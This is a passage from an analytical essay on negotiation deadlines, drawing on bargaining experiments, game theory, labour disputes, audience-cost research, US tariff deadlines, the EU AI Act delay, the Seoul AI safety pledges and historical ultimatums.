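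In a second version, the proposer could abandon the first responder and start again with another while the same clock kept running. With no deadline, the average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens. A three-minute deadline lowered it to 8.45, and to 7.07 in the last five games, when the players had more experience. So the deadline gave proposers more leverage when they had an alternative partner, and only one of the 225 games with this deadline ended without a deal.

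In these games, only one side could make offers. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015, both sides could make offers and send messages whenever they liked. Pairs of students played department heads dividing a salary budget. The one who had done better in a quiz could point to the company's past practice of paying the better performer two thirds, while the other could argue for an equal split. If they ran out of time, both got nothing.

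With ten minutes to bargain, 4 of 89 pairs failed to agree. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 pairs failed, and with 45 seconds, 38% did. Lack of time to type does not seem to explain the extra failures, because pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals on average. Among the pairs who agreed, the better performers averaged 59% with the ten-minute deadline and 60% with the 90-second one. The shorter deadline prevented deals without giving either side a noticeably larger share. This fits the three-round game, in which a deadline favours someone only if that person makes the last offer or has a better fallback.

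Time pressure looks better in many earlier experiments. Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues (1998) reviewed them and found that in most, people conceded and cooperated more when they had less time. But the effects depended on the incentives and on how many issues the parties had to settle. The Bilkent students had two conflicting ideas of a fair split, and the shorter deadline may have done more harm where their first demands were further apart.

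### What happens when contracts expire

Labour contract negotiations have much higher stakes than laboratory experiments, although contract expiry dates are softer deadlines. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, examined 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Only 12% settled before the old contract expired, 31% settled on the expiry date or the following day, and 57% went into dispute.

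The spike in settlements was brief. Of the negotiations still open on the expiry date, 15% settled that day, and 24% of the remainder settled the next day. The daily rate then fell to around 4%, and to about 2% within a week. The date clearly mattered, but most negotiations passed it without a deal.

They could do so because expiry did not end the relationship. In 47% of all negotiations, the union held out, with its members working under the old terms while talks continued. Only 10% involved a strike. American law generally required the employer to keep to the old terms until talks reached an impasse, so the old wage still mattered after the contract expired.

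Cramton and Tracy argue that a union compares the likely results of striking and of holding out, which means working under the old contract. If prices have risen sharply since that contract was signed, the old wage buys less, so holding out is less attractive. Lower unemployment may make it easier for strikers to find temporary work. Strikes were in fact more common after real wages or unemployment had fallen. Two unions with the same expiry date could therefore have quite different leverage, depending on how well their members could manage under the old contract or during a strike.

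Delay after the expiry date may also help the union judge how much the firm can afford, which the union doesn't know in Cramton and Tracy's model. In the model, a firm that gains a lot from its workers prefers to settle quickly at a high wage, while one that gains less would rather endure a dispute and pay a lower wage. By holding out, the second firm gives the union evidence that it can't pay as much. Half of the holdouts lasted more than about a month, so getting this evidence could be expensive.

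### When a deadline can help both sides

In theory, delay is wasteful when two sides disagree only about how to divide a fixed sum. Damiano and colleagues study a different problem, in which delay can help both sides make a better choice. In one of their examples, two firms are trying to agree on a common technical standard, and each knows whether its own proposal is good but can't prove it.

Suppose a good standard is worth 10 to each firm and a poor one is worth 4, with an extra 2 for the firm whose proposal wins. At most one proposal is good. A firm with a poor proposal would rather adopt a good rival standard (worth 10) than its own (worth 6), but it would rather keep its own than adopt another poor one (worth 4). It will give way immediately if it thinks the chance that the rival's proposal is also poor is less than two-thirds. In that case, there is no reason to give the firms extra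 time.

If the firm thinks the chance is higher, it will insist on its own proposal. Damiano and colleagues assume that a coin toss decides if neither firm gives way by the deadline. An immediate decision would therefore give the poor standard an even chance of beating a good one.

Waiting can improve on this because it costs both firms money, and a firm with a good proposal has more reason to bear that cost. It gains 8 if its own standard is adopted instead of the rival's poor one. Firms with poor proposals gradually give way, so the longer a rival holds out, the more likely its proposal is good.

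As the deadline gets close, concessions stop, because even a firm with a poor proposal is willing to wait for the end. If by then it has come to think there is less than a two-thirds chance that the rival's proposal is poor, it gives way at the last moment, which Damiano and colleagues call stalling. If it still thinks the chance is higher, it insists to the end and leaves the decision to a coin toss, which they call deadlock.

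A longer deadline helps in a deadlock, because it gives a firm with a poor proposal more time to concede before the coin toss. It hurts when the firms are only stalling, since the better standard would win at the deadline anyway and the extra time adds to the cost. It also hurts if the original deadline is so short that neither firm would start conceding even with the extra time. Stalling and deadlock look the same until the last moment, which makes it hard to decide whether to allow more time.

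The best deadline in this model is the shortest one that leads a firm with a poor proposal to give way by the end. The more each firm suspects that the other's proposal is poor, the longer this deadline has to be. But if both are almost sure, overcoming their suspicion would take so long that an immediate coin toss is better.

Damiano and colleagues compare this with divorce law in Virginia, which at the time required couples to separate for a year if they disagreed about a child's custody, visits or financial support, and for six months otherwise. The longer period fits the idea that harder disagreements need more time, although legislators may have had other reasons for it.

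The model assumes that the deadline is fixed before the talks begin. Negotiators who set their own deadline may not pick one that serves them both. *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines* models two parties who know everything about each other and whose choices determine both the deadline and how much of the surplus is lost after it. The result can be wasteful, and always is when the parties are very patient.

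## Should a negotiator reveal a private deadline?

Many negotiators face a private deadline, one that binds them but that the other party doesn't know about. Suppose a woman has to sell her piano before she flies abroad on Thursday evening, because her landlord will scrap anything she leaves behind. Only one buyer has come to see it. The piano is worth £1,000 to him, and he has no other way to get one. Should she tell him about the flight?

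In experiments, negotiators who revealed their deadlines did better than those who hid them, contrary to the conventional advice to keep quiet. One well-known theorem seems to support that advice, since it implies that any sign of an early deadline gives the other side a reason to wait.

### Why secret deadlines lead to waiting

In *Bargaining with Deadlines* (1999), Sandholm and Vulkan study two bargainers who are dividing a sum and can make or accept offers at any time. Each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. They prove that rational bargainers will both wait until the first deadline arrives, and that whoever faces it will then concede everything. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings write in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information* that both bargainers in this model know how much there is to divide and how likely each possible deadline is.

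An example shows why neither side offers a compromise earlier. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each has a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten days. If both wait, the one with the later deadline gets everything. A bargainer whose deadline is on day four will have the later deadline 40% of the time, so waiting is worth 40 on average, or 80 if the deadline is on day eight.

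Suppose A considers offering an even split at the start. If she expected B to accept, she would want to make this offer only if her deadline fell in the first five days, because otherwise waiting would be worth more than 50. So B can infer from the offer that A's deadline is probably early.

This makes B more willing to wait. If his own deadline is on day four, his chance of outlasting her rises from 40% to 80%. He should accept 50 only if his deadline falls within two and a half days.

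A can also work out that only a B with a deadline in the first two and a half days would accept. If her deadline is on day four, she would outlast any such B and take the whole 100 without making the offer, so she loses if he accepts and gains nothing if he refuses. She should therefore make the offer only if her deadline falls within the first day and a quarter.

But B can anticipate this too, and will then accept only if his deadline is less than about 15 hours away. Each further step halves the time again, until nobody would make or accept the offer. The same reasoning rules out other splits.

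A gives up everything when her deadline arrives because the only offer she can be sure B will accept at once is the whole 100. If she offered 50 at the last moment, B couldn't tell that it was the last moment. He would see the offer only as a sign of weakness and hold out for more, and she would have no time to try again.

Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases a bargainer's impatience or dislike of risk makes no difference to this result. Fatima and her colleagues modeled bargainers who change their offers gradually and keep their estimates of each other's deadlines private. In this model, the party with the later deadline still gets the whole surplus, but losses from delay do affect how well each side does.

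Both papers concern software that negotiates automatically, and people may find it harder to wait without responding. Waiting can also drive the other side away. Fong and Waisman (2025) analysed millions of negotiations on eBay and found that the longer one party took to respond, the less likely the other was to continue. Buyers also became less likely to buy the product when sellers delayed, according to Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026). An eBay buyer can often find another seller, so bargainers who have no one else to deal with might wait longer.

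### What Moore's experiments found

*Bounded Awareness* (Bazerman and Chugh, 2005) describes two experiments, reported in 2000, in which the psychologist Don Moore tested what happens when people negotiate with deadlines and what they expect to happen.

In the first, a buyer and a seller negotiated a simple deal, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Moore gave one of them a deadline and made sure both knew about it. The negotiators believed this put the party with the deadline at a disadvantage. But the other party could not make a deal after that time either, so the deadline limited both equally.

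In the second experiment, delay cost only one party money, which put that party at a real disadvantage. Moore let these negotiators impose a firm deadline on the talks as a remedy, but most declined.

Suppose a woman selling a piano has no deadline but pays £50 a day to store it. After ten days of talks, she has lost £500 and the buyer has lost nothing, so he can take his time. If she could set a final deadline of Thursday, she would limit her storage costs and he would risk losing the piano. Bazerman and Chugh think people overlook this because they focus on their own position and neglect the rules of the negotiation and the other side's choices.

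Moore also asked people to predict the effects of a deadline. The Program on Negotiation reports that even experienced negotiators thought a shared deadline would hurt them by forcing them to concede too early.

These experiments concern deadlines that both sides know about. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that negotiators who revealed a final deadline got better results than those who kept it secret, although most people expected the opposite.

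According to Moore, a hidden deadline makes the two sides concede at different speeds. Suppose the seller first asks £1,000 for the piano and the buyer offers nothing. He thinks they have ten days, so he plans to raise his offer by £50 a day until they meet at £500. By Thursday, four days later, he has reached only £200, and she has to accept that or leave the piano to be scrapped.

Her flight would end the talks for both of them, but she kept it secret, so only she was hurrying. If she had told him about it at the start, he would have known that he too had only four days. To reach £500 by Thursday, he would have had to raise his offer by £125 a day.

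A seller who tells the buyer she has a flight to catch also reduces the risk that they won't reach a deal. If he doesn't know about the flight, he may still be holding back his best offer when she leaves for the airport.

### Why an offer and a date have different effects

Sandholm and Vulkan's theorem is compatible with Moore's results because revealing a deadline is different from making a generous offer. The bargainers in the theorem can only make and accept offers. When A offers 50, B learns that A's deadline is probably early, but not when it is. B still has a reason to refuse, since A may offer more in an hour.

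Vague signs that a seller is in a weak position encourage the buyer to wait. Once he has seen her plane ticket, he knows that her offer on Thursday evening will be the last and that he will lose the piano if he refuses it.

*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) shows how a bargainer can gain from not knowing the time. In its model, one party makes offers and knows when the final round has arrived, while the other has lost track. In one solution, the proposer repeats the offer she prefers until the final round, and only then considers making the one the other party prefers. Her concession therefore reveals that it is the final round. His confusion gives him bargaining power because he can reasonably refuse an offer that he would accept if he knew it was the last. He would lose this power if the proposer could prove whether it was the final round.

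In Moore's explanation, people also concede gradually before the deadline, and faster when they have less time, whereas in the theorem nobody concedes until a deadline arrives. But the seller would have reason to show her ticket even to a buyer who never concedes early. They would both wait until Thursday evening, and the result would depend on who made the last offer. If each had an even chance of making it, she could expect about £500. If she kept the flight secret and he could stay longer, the theorem implies that she would get nothing.

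This argument works only if the buyer believes the seller. If mentioning a flight raises the price, sellers who aren't going anywhere have a reason to mention one too, so a sensible buyer will give little weight to the claim alone. This problem did not arise in Moore's first experiment, because the experimenter set the deadline and told both sides. Outside a laboratory, the seller needs a ticket, a letter from the landlord or some other evidence that would be hard to fake.

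A negotiator has even more reason to announce a deadline she sets herself than one she can't control. A flight, for example, will end the talks whether or not the other side knows about it. The Program on Negotiation points out that the basketball owners' deadline for cancelling the season would have been meaningless if they had kept it private, since the players would have expected the talks to continue.

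### When the other side loses nothing by waiting

The seller's advantage from disclosure also depends on what the buyer would have on Friday if they made no deal. The examples so far assume he would have no piano. Suppose instead that he could buy an equally good one elsewhere for £400. He would then gain £600 without her, so a deal by Thursday would account for only £400 of the £1,000. If they split that equally, she gets £200. She got the same price in the first example by keeping quiet, so she should be less confident that showing him the ticket will help.

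Now suppose the landlord gives away abandoned furniture instead of scrapping it, and has promised the piano to this buyer. If the buyer knows about the seller's flight, he will pay nothing on Thursday because he can have the piano for free on Friday. If he doesn't know, he might pay £200 on Wednesday. The conventional advice is right in this case, and she should keep the flight secret.

In all these cases, the seller has the same deadline and gets nothing if she misses it. So before she reveals it, she needs to find out how missing it would affect the buyer.

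*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, a 1998 review by Stuhlmacher and colleagues, found that time pressure had weaker effects on people who faced an inflexible opponent. A seller who reveals her deadline and then refuses to lower her price may therefore hurry the buyer less than she hoped.

### How far to trust the evidence

In an experiment reported in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, by Francesca Gino, negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives to a deal were strong or weak. The experiment varied the time pressure on negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were. Gino and Moore (2008) made the same case in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines: Disclosing Weaknesses Can Make You Stronger*.

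Readers have serious reasons not to rely on this work. After an investigation, Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers on other subjects. The 2008 paper was not one of them. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She has denied wrongdoing.

After the allegations became public, some of Gino's co-authors set up a website to record who had handled the data in their joint papers. In June 2024 Moore stated there that Gino had conducted the study in the 2008 paper and collected and analysed its data. He also linked to the original materials and data, so other researchers can examine them. Moore's name on the paper is therefore no independent assurance that the results are right, although his statement doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. Popular advice often draws on both researchers, as Esade's article on time pressure does, so readers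 may not notice which claims depend on Gino's data.

Without her data, the claim about weak fallbacks has some support from theory. The woman selling the piano has no fallback, yet in the first example she gains £300 by revealing her flight, because the buyer has no fallback either. But that gain is calculated, not observed, and only a new experiment could show that real negotiators in her position do as well.

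Moore's own experiments are better evidence for the general claim, although no independent team seems to have published a direct replication. They support telling the other side about a deadline early, if the negotiator can prove the deadline is real and missing it would hurt both sides. They don't show how much she would gain in a high-stakes negotiation, where the other side could investigate her deadline and look for alternatives before it arrived.

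Later research also qualifies Moore's finding that people misjudge deadlines. Au and Lau (2015), in *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, suspected that the order of the questions was partly responsible, because people who first estimate the price they will get may still be thinking about their own results when they judge the deadline. When Au and Lau asked about the deadline's general influence first, people no longer thought it would hurt them more than their opponents.

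A second study influenced these beliefs before pairs of people negotiated under a tight deadline. Pairs without the mistaken belief began with limits that were closer together, but they were no more likely to reach a deal and their final prices were no different. So the mistake may do little harm once both sides know the deadline, though it could still matter earlier if it leads someone to keep a deadline secret.

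An experiment led from the University of Texas at Dallas could help explain how uncertainty about a deadline affects bargaining. In *Bargaining and Deadlines*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025) planned to have 384 people bargain over prices for 20 rounds each, with changing partners. In some rounds, the talks would end after exactly 90 seconds. In others, they would end at a random moment up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds later. Only some participants would know what the goods were worth to the other side. For half of all participants, the payoff would shrink slightly as the talks went on.

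The researchers will measure how often pairs fail to agree and how long they take. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, about a quarter of pairs failed to agree even when a deal could have benefited both. The new experiment is large enough to detect a change of about eight percentage points. The researchers planned to finish by the end of March 2026, but no results seem to have appeared. The results will not settle whether the piano seller should show her ticket, because both bargainers in each pair face the same uncertainty and neither has a date to reveal.

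## What does it cost to move an announced date?

Unlike the piano seller, who can't move her flight, a government that has announced a tariff for 1 June can postpone it on 31 May. The country facing the tariff knows this, so the date gives leverage only if moving it would hurt the government. Schelling and Fearon both assumed that a leader's own public would punish the leader for backing down. There are few direct historical tests of this, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for an empty threat avoid making one, so political scientists have turned to surveys.

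### How much audiences punish

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge a president's handling of an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States doesn't fight in either version, so any difference in approval measures the reaction to the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's government, motives and strength, and how far the president escalated before backing down. The empty threat lowered support for the president by about 16 percentage points, and support fell more when he had escalated further.

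Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, used almost the same story but added presidents who promised to stay out and then fought. They surveyed 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014.

| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| He would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| He would fight | Stayed out | 29% |
| He would fight | Stayed out, after receiving new information | 65% |
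| He would fight | Fought | 53% |
| He would stay out | Fought | 41% |
| He would stay out | Fought, after receiving new information | 51% |

Without new information, the penalty was 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. The second figure matters for any announced halt, since a halt is a promise not to act. But it is less certain than the first, because when researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, they again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for abandoning a promise to stay out.

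Some of the 22 points may not be a penalty for breaking one's word. Kertzer and Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that audiences punish leaders for belligerence as well as inconsistency, meaning that some people dislike the threat itself. Levy's figures allow a rough split. Suppose a threat always costs a president *b* points and inconsistency always costs *i*. The president who threatened and stayed out loses both, so *i* + *b* = 22. Of the two presidents who fought, one lost *b* for threatening and the other lost *i* for changing course, so *i* − *b* = 12. That makes *i* 17 and *b* 5. The assumptions are crude, and Levy and colleagues offer other reasons for the gap, such as that people were more willing to assume that a president who went to war after all had learned something new.

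By the time the date arrives, a leader has already lost approval for belligerence, and carrying out the threat won't win it back. Only the penalty for inconsistency gives him a reason to follow through. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes much of the measured penalty to voters who conclude that the leader is incompetent. He may be able to avoid that judgment by explaining why he moved the date.

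The basic finding has also held up outside the United States. In early 2023 researchers ran the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 2,000 people in each country. An empty threat lowered approval in all seven countries, though the average drop was about half as large as in an earlier American study.

Whether a penalty of this size binds a leader depends on what he would suffer by keeping his word. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the penalty for an empty threat with the political damage of going to war. In Levy's survey, the president who fought had 24 points more support than the one who backed down. That gap may overstate the incentive to fight, because the respondents didn't know how the war would turn out, and a president choosing whether to start one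 has to think about casualties.

The other side also has to know about the penalty. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened to remove an American military base by force and then did nothing. Respondents expected his approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if he had made no threat. They expected a similar drop for a dictator and an elected leader, which counts against the idea that democracies have a special advantage in making threats.

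### Why historians find so few cases

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats that would be hard to back down from. They spoke of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or when they would follow. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which Snyder and Borghard cite, found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always already decided to fight, and some wanted an excuse to attack.

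Snyder and Borghard also found that publics cared more about the policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few penalties they found came from publics that already wanted a hard line and would probably have resented weakness even if the leader had made no threat.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He argued that even when leaders did commit themselves, their opponents paid little attention, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Khrushchev, for instance, seems to have given little thought to Kennedy's domestic troubles during the Cuban crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the answers of Takei's respondents, but they were ordinary Americans whom the survey had asked to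 think about a foreign leader's approval.

Slantchev replied that part of Trachtenberg's criticism concerns a claim about democracies that the theory doesn't make. Also, if leaders keep their threats vague because breaking a clear one would hurt them, the scarcity of broken threats is partly evidence for the penalty. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around this problem by fitting a model of escalation to real disputes. They estimated that a country with higher audience costs is more willing to start a dispute, since the costs help it stand firm and push its opponent to back down. But their estimate depends on the model, and it doesn't answer the historians' point about vagueness. If leaders avoided the penalty by keeping their threats vague, it can't have given them much leverage in the crises that did occur.

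A public deadline removes much of this vagueness, so the historical record may understate what happens to a leader who sets one and misses it. But setting a deadline doesn't make the public care whether it is met. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, built and tested a model in which citizens weigh a broken commitment against what they gain from the outcome. They punish leaders less when the issue is complicated or important to them, so commitments bind leaders least in some of the negotiations where leaders most want to be bound. Publicity can even backfire. *Untying Hands After Public Threats* models a leader who draws attention to an existing threat and thereby reveals that the public doesn't want to fight.

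### When a reason is enough

In Levy's table, a president who threatened force and then stayed out had 65% approval if he had received new information, more than one who had promised to stay out from the start. Levendusky and Horowitz found a weaker version of this effect in 2012. In their survey, 39% approved of a president who backed down after new information and 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance.

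In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) ran a similar experiment between Donald Trump's 2016 election and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for backing down. He could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted his credibility accepted this justification.

Levy's respondents were told as a fact that new information had arrived and that military experts agreed with the president's decision. A real president has to persuade voters of both while his opponents deny them. Still, if a sentence about the national interest removes part of the penalty, a target would be unwise to treat a public date as fixed. It should consider what excuse the announcer might have by then for moving the date, and whether it could supply one itself.

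### Credibility against reversibility

A deadline is a weaker threat if the negotiator who announced it can easily excuse moving it. But a negotiator who has no way to move it may have to carry out the threat even when doing so no longer makes sense. The best penalty for moving a deadline is therefore large enough to discourage easy excuses but small enough to allow a change when circumstances call for one.

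Suppose a restaurant chain owes a supplier 40, and the supplier says it will stop deliveries on 1 June unless the chain pays. The supplier has no other way to collect. A stoppage would cost the chain 60 and would normally cost the supplier 20. But there is a one in four chance that the supplier will have lost its other main customer by June, and then a stoppage would cost it 80.

If backing down costs the supplier nothing, it will never stop deliveries, and the chain won't pay. Suppose instead that the supplier has promised its other customers rebates worth 30 in total if it keeps supplying a chain that hasn't paid. In the normal case it will stop deliveries, because stopping costs it 20 and backing down would cost 30. In the bad case it will back down. The chain then faces a 75% chance of losing 60, an average loss of 45, so it does better to pay the 40.

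Rebates worth 100 would make a stoppage certain, but the chain was going to pay anyway. If the chain turns out to have no cash, a supplier that has lost its other customer must either stop deliveries at a cost of 80 or hand over the 100. With the smaller rebates, it can back down for 30. The larger penalty is worth having only if the smaller one isn't enough to make the chain pay. If the debt were 50, for example, a 75% risk of stoppage wouldn't persuade the chain to pay, but a certain stoppage would.

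The supplier could also include a conditional extension in the announcement. It might say that deliveries will stop on 1 June unless the chain has paid half by then, in which case they will stop on 15 June. The chain can get more time only by paying, and the supplier keeps its word either way. This is safer than granting an extension on 1 June, when the chain has paid nothing and will expect another.

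A review clause lets the supplier reconsider if some stated event occurs, such as the loss of the other customer. It works best if the chain can check the event but can't cause it. If the supplier may reconsider whenever "circumstances change", the clause is worth no more than the vague threats Snyder and Borghard describe. They list excuses leaders have later made for such threats, including that a small gesture had already carried out the threat, or that the opponent had conceded something else. If the supplier names the event in advance, the chain at least knows what would count as a reason to reconsider.

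Unplanned extensions damage a government's credibility more as they accumulate. Suppose a target thinks a government is equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a bluffing government always postpones its deadline while a serious one does so one time in five. After one postponement, the chance that the government is serious falls to one in six, and after two, to one in 26. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, cite evidence that targets give in more readily to governments that have carried out earlier threats. Their own analysis found that threats also worked better when the sanctions would hurt the target more, so a government with a poor record can still get concessions if its threat is big enough.

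### The American tariff deadlines

Trump's second administration announced a long series of tariff dates in 2025 and early 2026. The table lists nine of the most prominent.

| Announced date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | 25% on Canada and Mexico | Postponed for a month |
| 4 March 2025 | The same tariffs | Took effect; large exemptions two days later |
| 9 April 2025 | Higher rates on dozens of countries | Took effect; paused the same day, except for China |
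| 1 June 2025 | 50% on the European Union | Postponed to 9 July |
| 9 July 2025 | End of the April pause | Postponed to 1 August |
| 1 August 2025 | New rates by country | Some partners settled; Canada's rate rose; Mexico got 90 more days; most other rates began on 7 August |
| 12 August 2025 | End of a truce with China | Extended to November 2025, then to November 2026 |
| 27 August 2025 | A further 25% on India | Took effect |
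| 1 February 2026 | 10% on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland | Withdrawn |

Four of these dates moved before they arrived, and Trump dropped a fifth threat. Three tariffs took effect on schedule, but he scaled back two within 48 hours. The August date had mixed results.

Investors noticed Trump's postponements, and in May 2025 the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong popularised the term "TACO trade", for "Trump always chickens out", to describe buying shares after a tariff threat in the expectation of a retreat. American shares lost more than 10% in the two days after Trump announced the April tariffs, but less than 1% when he sent letters on 7 July threatening Japan and South Korea with 25% tariffs. Part of the difference is that the July rates resembled ones investors had already seen. If investors stay calm because they expect a postponement, they may make one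 less likely, since falling share prices were one of the pressures on Trump to pause in April.

Trading partners took the dates more seriously than investors did. The European Union, Japan and South Korea all settled in the last ten days of July, accepting a general rate of 15% when Trump had threatened 30% or 25%. Settling could make sense even if they thought he probably wouldn't carry out the threat. Suppose a country already faces a 10% tariff and can either accept 15% or risk 30%. If it refuses and the date moves again, it keeps paying 10%. A one in four chance of 30% makes its average rate 15%, so it has a reason to settle if the risk is any higher. This fits Walentek's finding about costly threats, and it explains how a government can miss most of its dates and still gain from them.

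The partners had other reasons to settle, including their dependence on American military protection, so the dates only partly explain why they did. Some of the leverage also depended on uncertain law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers behind most of these tariffs didn't authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary tariff under a law that didn't let him extend it past 150 days without Congress's approval.

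### The European Union's AI Act

The EU set its deadline for high-risk AI in law, which should make a deadline harder to move. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and another year for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The rules include requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight.

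Industry and some governments pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. It had a good reason: the technical standards were late, and companies couldn't easily show compliance until they were finished.

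The Commission's proposal amounted to a review clause. The rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and at the latest on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments preferred certainty, and in May 2026 they agreed to use those two latest dates as fixed dates. The old date still put pressure on the legislators, since the rules would have applied from then if they hadn't changed the law in time.

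Companies that had prepared for August 2026 lost something, but probably less than they might complain of. Suppose a firm spent €1 million on compliance and could have waited 16 months. At an interest rate of 5%, spending early cost it about €67,000. The work keeps most of its value if the rules stay the same, and customers may want the assurance anyway. The firm loses more if the final standards force it to redo the work, or if a rival used the same months and money to win customers. The delay may hurt the EU more than these firms. A firm that watched the Commission rule out a pause in July and propose one in November has reason to start preparing late for December 2027, and if enough firms do, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay.

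### The Seoul pledge

AI companies faced no legal penalty for missing the date they accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised that by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, they would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more joined later.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in a review the following month, including Cohere and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs before Seoul, so the date changed little for them. Naver and Magic published during 2024. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 published within about ten days of the summit's opening, the same late rush that Roth and colleagues saw in the laboratory. Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu were among those that had published no framework by the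 summit. Some companies probably published sooner because of the date, but it couldn't ensure that their policies were good.

The twelfth company, Elon Musk's xAI, suffered little for being late. It met the date with a draft, which said a revised version would follow within three months. That deadline passed in May without one, and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, pointed this out. In July the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The company published its finished framework on 20 August, after the EU's AI Act had begun to require one from developers of the most capable models.

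## Do dated ultimatums get what they demand?

xAI could miss its deadline cheaply because nobody had threatened to punish it. An ultimatum names a penalty as well as a date. Tim Sweijs, research director at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, collected 87 of them for *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* (2023). According to his centre, HCSS, the targets complied in almost half of the cases, which is more than many scholars had expected.

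### What followed 87 ultimatums

Sweijs looked for threats made between 1920 and 2020 that contained a specific demand, a deadline and a promise of violent punishment. This excludes threats of force that had no deadline, and demands backed only by sanctions. His cases include Japan's ultimatums to China in the 1930s, American ultimatums to Iraq in the 1990s and 2000s, and the Saudi-led coalition's ultimatum to Qatar in 2017.

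He sorts ultimatums into four types. A dictate is an order from a state so much stronger than the target that the target has little choice. A conditional war declaration comes from a state that is ready to fight, as Britain was when it gave Germany two hours on 3 September 1939 to promise to leave Poland. A bluff comes from a state that doesn't intend to carry out its threat. In a brinkmanship ultimatum, carrying out the threat would badly hurt both sides, and each hopes the other will give way first.

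An overall compliance rate combines different kinds of ultimatums, although the states issuing them may want different things. A state that issues a conditional war declaration may hope for a refusal. Austria's leaders did in July 1914, when they sent Serbia demands harsh enough to give them a public reason for war.

The target may also be unable to tell whether an ultimatum is a bluff. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, which makes the threat look like a bluff, but Western governments did not know during those six months that he would.

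Refusal often led to escalation, and HCSS reports that the threatening state then got what it had demanded in most cases. This is a success only if the state didn't mind fighting. For example, the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait, but the ultimatum didn't prevent a war. Iraq stayed, and an American-led coalition drove its army out.

### Threats with and without dates

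Isolating the deadline's effect would require comparing these cases with similar threats that had no deadline. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) comes closest to offering that comparison. It covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it didn't. Threats were included with or without a deadline, and few had an explicit one, because leaders often prefer to keep their options open. The targets complied in full 41% of the time.

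That is a little lower than the rate for Sweijs's ultimatums, but the gap is weak evidence that deadlines help. With so few cases, a difference of a few percentage points could easily arise by chance. Sechser also didn't record which threats had deadlines, so some of his cases are ultimatums too. The two researchers may also have judged partial compliance differently.

Sechser did record several other features of the threats and of the states that made them.

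| The threatening state | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 12.5% |
| Spent more than the target on its military | 36% |
| Spent less than the target | 60% |
| Was a democracy | 40% |
| Was not a democracy | 42% |

The first two rows suggest that targets pay more attention to troops than to words. Sechser sees this and the democracies' unremarkable record as reason to doubt Fearon's finding that leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

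The figures on military spending are stranger. Taken at face value, they suggest that a government could make its threats more effective by shrinking its army. Sechser has argued that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous because that state may make further demands. Powerful states may also demand more from the start, or pick harder disputes.

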